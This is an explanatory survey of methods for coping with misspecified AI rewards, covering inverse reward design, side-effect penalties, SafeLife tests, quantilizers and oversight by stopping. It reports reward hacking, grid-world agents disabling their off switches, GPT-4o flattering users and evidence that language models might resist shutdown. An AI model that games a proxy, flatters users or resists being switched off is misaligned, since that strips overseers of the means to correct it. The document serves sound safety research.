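*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who expects her robot to meet only dirt paths and grass. Her reward favours reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass. Later the robot comes across lava. Adding a huge penalty for lava would not have changed its behaviour on her test map, so the reward she wrote is no evidence about lava. Inverse reward design works out which true rewards are plausible, given the reward the designer wrote and the situations she had in mind. A later method by He and Dragan, which searches for revealing test situations, is based on the same calculation.

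Uncertainty about the reward doesn't by itself make the robot careful. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step and can take either a direct route of 6 steps, 2 of them over lava, or a 10-step detour around the lava. The weight on each step over lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10. These weights average to 0, so a robot that maximizes its expected reward crosses the lava, because the direct route's expected score is −6 and the detour's is −10.

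| Weight on lava | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −26 | −10 |
| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| 10 | 14 | −10 |
| Average | −6 | −10 |
| Worst case | −26 | −10 |

A robot that maximises its average reward over the plausible weights walks through the lava, as it would if it took the weight on lava to be zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst plausible weights, which makes it take the detour.

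Worst-case planning needs a reference point, because rewards have no natural zero. If one option happens to measure zero on every attribute, the robot will pick it unless another option is better under every plausible set of weights. Comparing each plan with the average attribute totals from the training map worked best in the trials. If plans were compared with the robot's starting position, the robot would tend to stay put whenever it was very unsure.

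The tests used simulated maps. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test map was 5 per cent lava. In the simpler versions, the robot's sensors identified each type of terrain. In one of these versions, the robot had two sets of sensors that always agreed in training, but on lava one set reported grass and the other reported the target. A robot that took its reward literally could head for the false target, while the cautious robot went to a target that both sets recognised.

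In a harder version, the designer forgot about lava and the robot had no lava sensor. It received 50 numbers describing each square, and the designer fitted the reward to 1,000 examples of familiar terrain. The cautious robot still avoided the lava. Both robots did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that had to label every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one patch of lava for the target.

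No human designer took part in these tests. A robot using the method also avoids anything unfamiliar, even good things, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. They expect that the robot will make better use of its uncertainty by asking the designer follow-up questions.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that the method is also limited by its reliance on the reward being right in the training environment. If the delivery company tested its time-only reward in heavy traffic, the van would remain unsure how much energy mattered and could slow down on an open road, provided energy was among the attributes it considered. If the company instead tested the reward on an open road and kept it, the van would treat 150 km/h as approved.

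### Penalising side effects

A side effect is a change to the surroundings that the task does not require, such as a broken vase. Amodei and colleagues doubted that a designer could list them all, so several researchers have tried a general penalty for disturbance:

reward for a step = task reward − β × difference from a baseline

The baseline is a state of the world to compare with, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to a ban because some tasks require irreversible changes. A robot has to break eggs to make an omelette, and a large enough reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty, but the small gain from walking through a vase does not.

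Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure disturbance by what the agent could still achieve. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random and unrelated to the task. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most the agent could collect of auxiliary reward i if it took action a in situation s and pursued only that reward afterwards. Then

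penalised reward = R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

where "nothing" means taking no action for one step.

Suppose a robot has two auxiliary rewards and could collect 10 of the first and 6 of the second after doing nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner, where it will stay stuck, cuts what the robot could collect of the first to 4. The penalty is 6/16 of λ, or 0.25 at the λ of 0.67 used in the main tests. Pushing the crate aside cuts the first only to 9, for a penalty of 0.04. Turner and colleagues argue that an action that reduces the agent's ability to pursue many different aims probably also reduces its ability to pursue the true one, even if nobody has specified it.

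Relative reachability, a measure proposed by Krakovna and colleagues, is the average reduction in how easily the agent could reach each possible state. It is higher when the agent breaks a hundred vases than when it breaks one. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, reaches its maximum after the first vase.

### How the choice of baseline can backfire

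The starting state is an obvious baseline, but the world also changes without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a small grid world where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state cannot be restored. With this baseline, agents penalised by either relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt.

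Penalizing the agent for differences from a world in which it never acted removes that incentive but creates another, to undo what it was rewarded for doing. In a second grid world, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a disturbance at every later step. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

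Turner and colleagues' agent compares each action with doing nothing for just that step, and simulates several steps ahead to catch delayed effects. They tested different versions of it in five grid worlds. The table shows whether each agent caused the unwanted effect.

| Agent | Crate stuck in corner | Person bumped | Off switch disabled | Rescued vase put back | Pallet blocked on its way to a person |
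|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Attainable utility, compared with one step of doing nothing | No | No | No | No | No |
| The same, compared with the starting state | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same, compared with never acting | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| The same, penalising only losses | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| The same, without simulating ahead | No | No | Yes | No | No |
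| Relative reachability | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Relative reachability failed two tests because the version used penalised only losses of reachability and compared the world with one in which the agent never acted. Turner and colleagues expect it to pass every test if it uses their design choices instead.

Penalising only losses of ability does not discourage an agent from disabling its off switch, because doing so makes the agent more able to pursue almost any aim. Penalising gains as well can discourage this, but according to Krakovna and colleagues, it also gets in the way of desirable changes.

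A large penalty weight λ stops the agent from completing its task. Reaching the goal ended the run, so every auxiliary total fell to zero and the penalty was exactly λ. The goal was worth 1, so the net reward was 1 − λ, and the agent never finished when λ was above 1. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent becomes useful.

Even the one-step comparison assumes that doing nothing is harmless. On a winding road, a driver who does nothing will crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that a car would therefore receive no penalty for spilling its passengers' coffee, because the imagined crash would spill it too.

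### Tests in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) describes a larger test built from Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red ones. Fragile green patterns nearby carry no points. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

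The damage score compares the final patterns with what would have happened without the agent, and 0 means no damage. Agents don't see this score in training, because a penalty specific to green cells would reveal which cells to protect. Wainwright and Eckersley instead tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state.

| Task | Penalty per cell | Task completed | Damage to green patterns | Damage to yellow patterns |
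|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, no spawners | 0 | 48% | 0.35 | – |
| | 1 | 42% | 0.21 | – |
| | 2 | 27% | 0.13 | – |
| Remove patterns, with spawners | 0 | 76% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| | 0.5 | 70% | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| | 1.5 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Reach the exit | 0 | 64% | 0.62 | – |
| | 0.1 | 6.7% | 0.65 | – |
| | 0.2 | 3.4% | 0.75 | – |

Without spawners, the penalty made the agent somewhat safer but reduced its performance. With spawners, a moderate penalty led the agent to suppress the yellow patterns, because every new cell was a change from the starting state. A large penalty led it to do almost nothing. When the task was to reach the exit, even a small penalty ruined performance without protecting the green patterns, although that agent had no memory and often got stuck even without the penalty.

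Attainable utility preservation did better. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used the method with a single auxiliary reward, produced by a network that had learned to compress the agent's view of the grid into one number. The table compares the resulting agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
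|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% as many |
| Remove patterns | About the same | About 75% as many |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% as many |
| Build patterns, with spawners | 11% higher | 39% as many |

The simple penalty on changed cells prevented more damage than this in two of the tasks without spawners, but it earned less reward. In the tasks with spawners, it usually earned no reward.

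These agents faced the same levels in testing as in training, usually only eight. In a separate experiment, side effects tended to increase with the number of levels, though the penalised agents still caused fewer than the unpenalised ones. Raising λ far enough again produced an agent that stopped moving. Turner and colleagues also could not fully explain their results. They had expected more auxiliary rewards to help, as in the small grid worlds, and the results with four and eight surprised them.

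*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the agent is in use instead of fixing it in advance, and provides a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The designer doesn't have to guess λ, but somebody still has to define which outcomes are undesirable.

### Choosing a good plan instead of the best one

A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits optimisation directly. Cross and colleagues describe it as an agent that picks an action from the top fraction q of those available instead of taking the best one.

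Suppose a delivery company has 1,000 possible plans. The proxy scores 999 of them accurately, and their values are spaced evenly from 0.1 to 99.9. A fault in the proxy gives the remaining plan a score of 200, although its true value is −1,000. The quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction of plans by proxy score.

| Choose from | Chance of the faulty plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
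| The single best plan | 100% | −1,000 |
| The top 1% | 10% | −10.5 |
| The top 10% | 1% | 84.1 |
| The top 50% | 0.2% | 72.9 |
| All plans | 0.1% | 49.0 |

A quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to pick any given plan as a random choice from the whole pool would be. If disastrous plans make up a share p of the pool, the chance of picking one is at most p/q. The designer needs a rough idea of p to choose q well, and the pool has to be mostly safe. The risk also grows with repeated use. With a 1 per cent chance each time, a company that made 100 independent choices would have a 63 per cent chance of picking the faulty plan at least once.

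Cross and colleagues favour such designs because their theorems show how much harm an agent can do by fully optimising a slightly wrong proxy. They also suggest that a quantilizer might be easier to correct than an agent that maximises its reward.

### Stopping training early

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a rule for ending training before the true reward begins to fall. It uses the directions from Skalse and colleagues' proof, along which each return rises fastest. Suppose the designer knows that the directions for the proxy and the true reward are at most 30 degrees apart. If training moves in a direction less than 60 degrees from the proxy's, it is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, so the true reward is rising. As the agent runs out of easy improvements, training has to turn further from the proxy's direction. The rule stops training when the angle reaches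 60 degrees, because the true reward is then no longer guaranteed to rise.

The rule prevented over-optimisation in every test. It also lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it has to allow for the worst true reward within the stated angle. A designer who has left out an objective without realising it may have no sound basis for stating that angle.

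### Staying close to a trusted policy

A designer may already have a policy that works tolerably well, such as one copied from human drivers. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) considers a proxy whose correlation with the true reward is r when the trusted policy is in control. The correlation may disappear once training leads the agent into situations that the trusted policy hardly ever meets. The paper proves that

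gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Each gain is measured relative to the trusted policy, in standard deviations of that reward. χ² measures how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the trusted policy's. It is 0 if the two behave identically, and 1 if the things the new policy does are, on average, twice as common under it as under the trusted policy.

Suppose r is 0.8. If training raises the proxy by 0.9 standard deviations and χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.4. If training raises the proxy by 1.1 but χ² is 4, the lower bound is about −0.1, so the true reward may have fallen.

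This method can catch behaviour like that of Pan and colleagues' agents, which parked cars on the slip road. Human drivers hardly ever stop there indefinitely. If a human-like policy spends one step in 1,000 stopped on the slip road and the new policy spends half its steps there, χ² is about 249. The proxy would then have to rise by about 9.5 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any improvement.

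The remedy is to subtract a penalty for departing from the trusted policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, sets the penalty's strength at the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), where r is the proxy's correlation with the true reward. The square root is 0.44 when r is 0.9 and 0.87 when r is 0.5, so the penalty keeps the agent closer to familiar behaviour when the proxy is less reliable. The designer still has to estimate r, which requires some way of judging the true reward on ordinary behaviour. The penalty also discourages unfamiliar behaviour that would be much better.

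### Freezing or updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who proved that omitted attributes fall to their minimum, also proposed ways to prevent it. The simplest is to forbid the agent from changing any attribute that its proxy leaves out. On their example website, the agent could then use only the spare resources, so true utility would rise and then stay level instead of falling. For this to work in general, the proxy must assign the correct value to the included attributes while the others stay fixed. The agent must also avoid affecting a large set of things that nobody has listed. Side-effect penalties attempt to do this, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect it to remain difficult.

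Another proposal is for people to replace the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources. If the agent might waste resources, the only safe course is to switch it off immediately. If it wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react, each round increases utility until the most valuable omitted attribute adds as much per unit of resources as the least valuable one in the proxy.

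Combining the two proposals leads to the best state. In each round, the proxy includes only the attribute worth most per unit of resources and the one worth least, and the agent holds the rest fixed. Suppose the website starts with revenue at 8, engagement at 5, diversity at 3 and well-being at 1.4, for a true utility of 17.4. The agent first shifts resources from revenue to well-being until both are at 5.7, which raises true utility to 19.5. It can then shift resources from either of those to diversity, which raises true utility to 19.9. Further rounds approach the maximum of 20.

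Neth objects that these schemes depend on measuring what the designer could not measure. The website's owners left out well-being because it is hard to measure, yet the first exchange requires them to know that it is very low and how valuable an increase would be. The agent must also hold other attributes constant, though it cannot observe them all. A designer who could do all this would have little need for a proxy. Neth still accepts the broader lesson that changing the proxy over time can sometimes help. Optimising several proxies at once and requiring good results on all of them may also help, but they can all omit the same thing.

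### Stopping when things get worse

Neth's own suggestion requires less information. The designer writes the best proxy available and lets the agent optimise it while people monitor whether things are getting better or worse overall. If things get worse, the designer stops the agent, tries to write a better proxy and starts again. This process may never reach the best state, and it can leave things slightly worse than before, because true utility may start to fall immediately.

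People must also notice the decline, which is hard when the damage is slow or affects something nobody measures. OpenAI began withdrawing an update that made GPT-4o flatter users after four days, but Facebook took about three years to stop giving weight to angry reactions. A decline can also have a cause other than the agent, such as a natural disaster or a hostile group. In that case the agent may be helping, and stopping it would be a mistake. An agent can also do harm while other events keep the overall trend upwards.

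Finally, the designer has to be able to stop the agent. An institution may have legal reasons to keep pursuing a failing target, and an AI system might resist being switched off. Neth cites some evidence of this in language models, though it is unclear how much of it is role-play. In the grid worlds, the agent using attainable utility preservation left the off switch alone when it could simulate several steps ahead, but not when it couldn't. Neth still thinks making a reliable off switch is easier than finding the right proxy for every state of the world.
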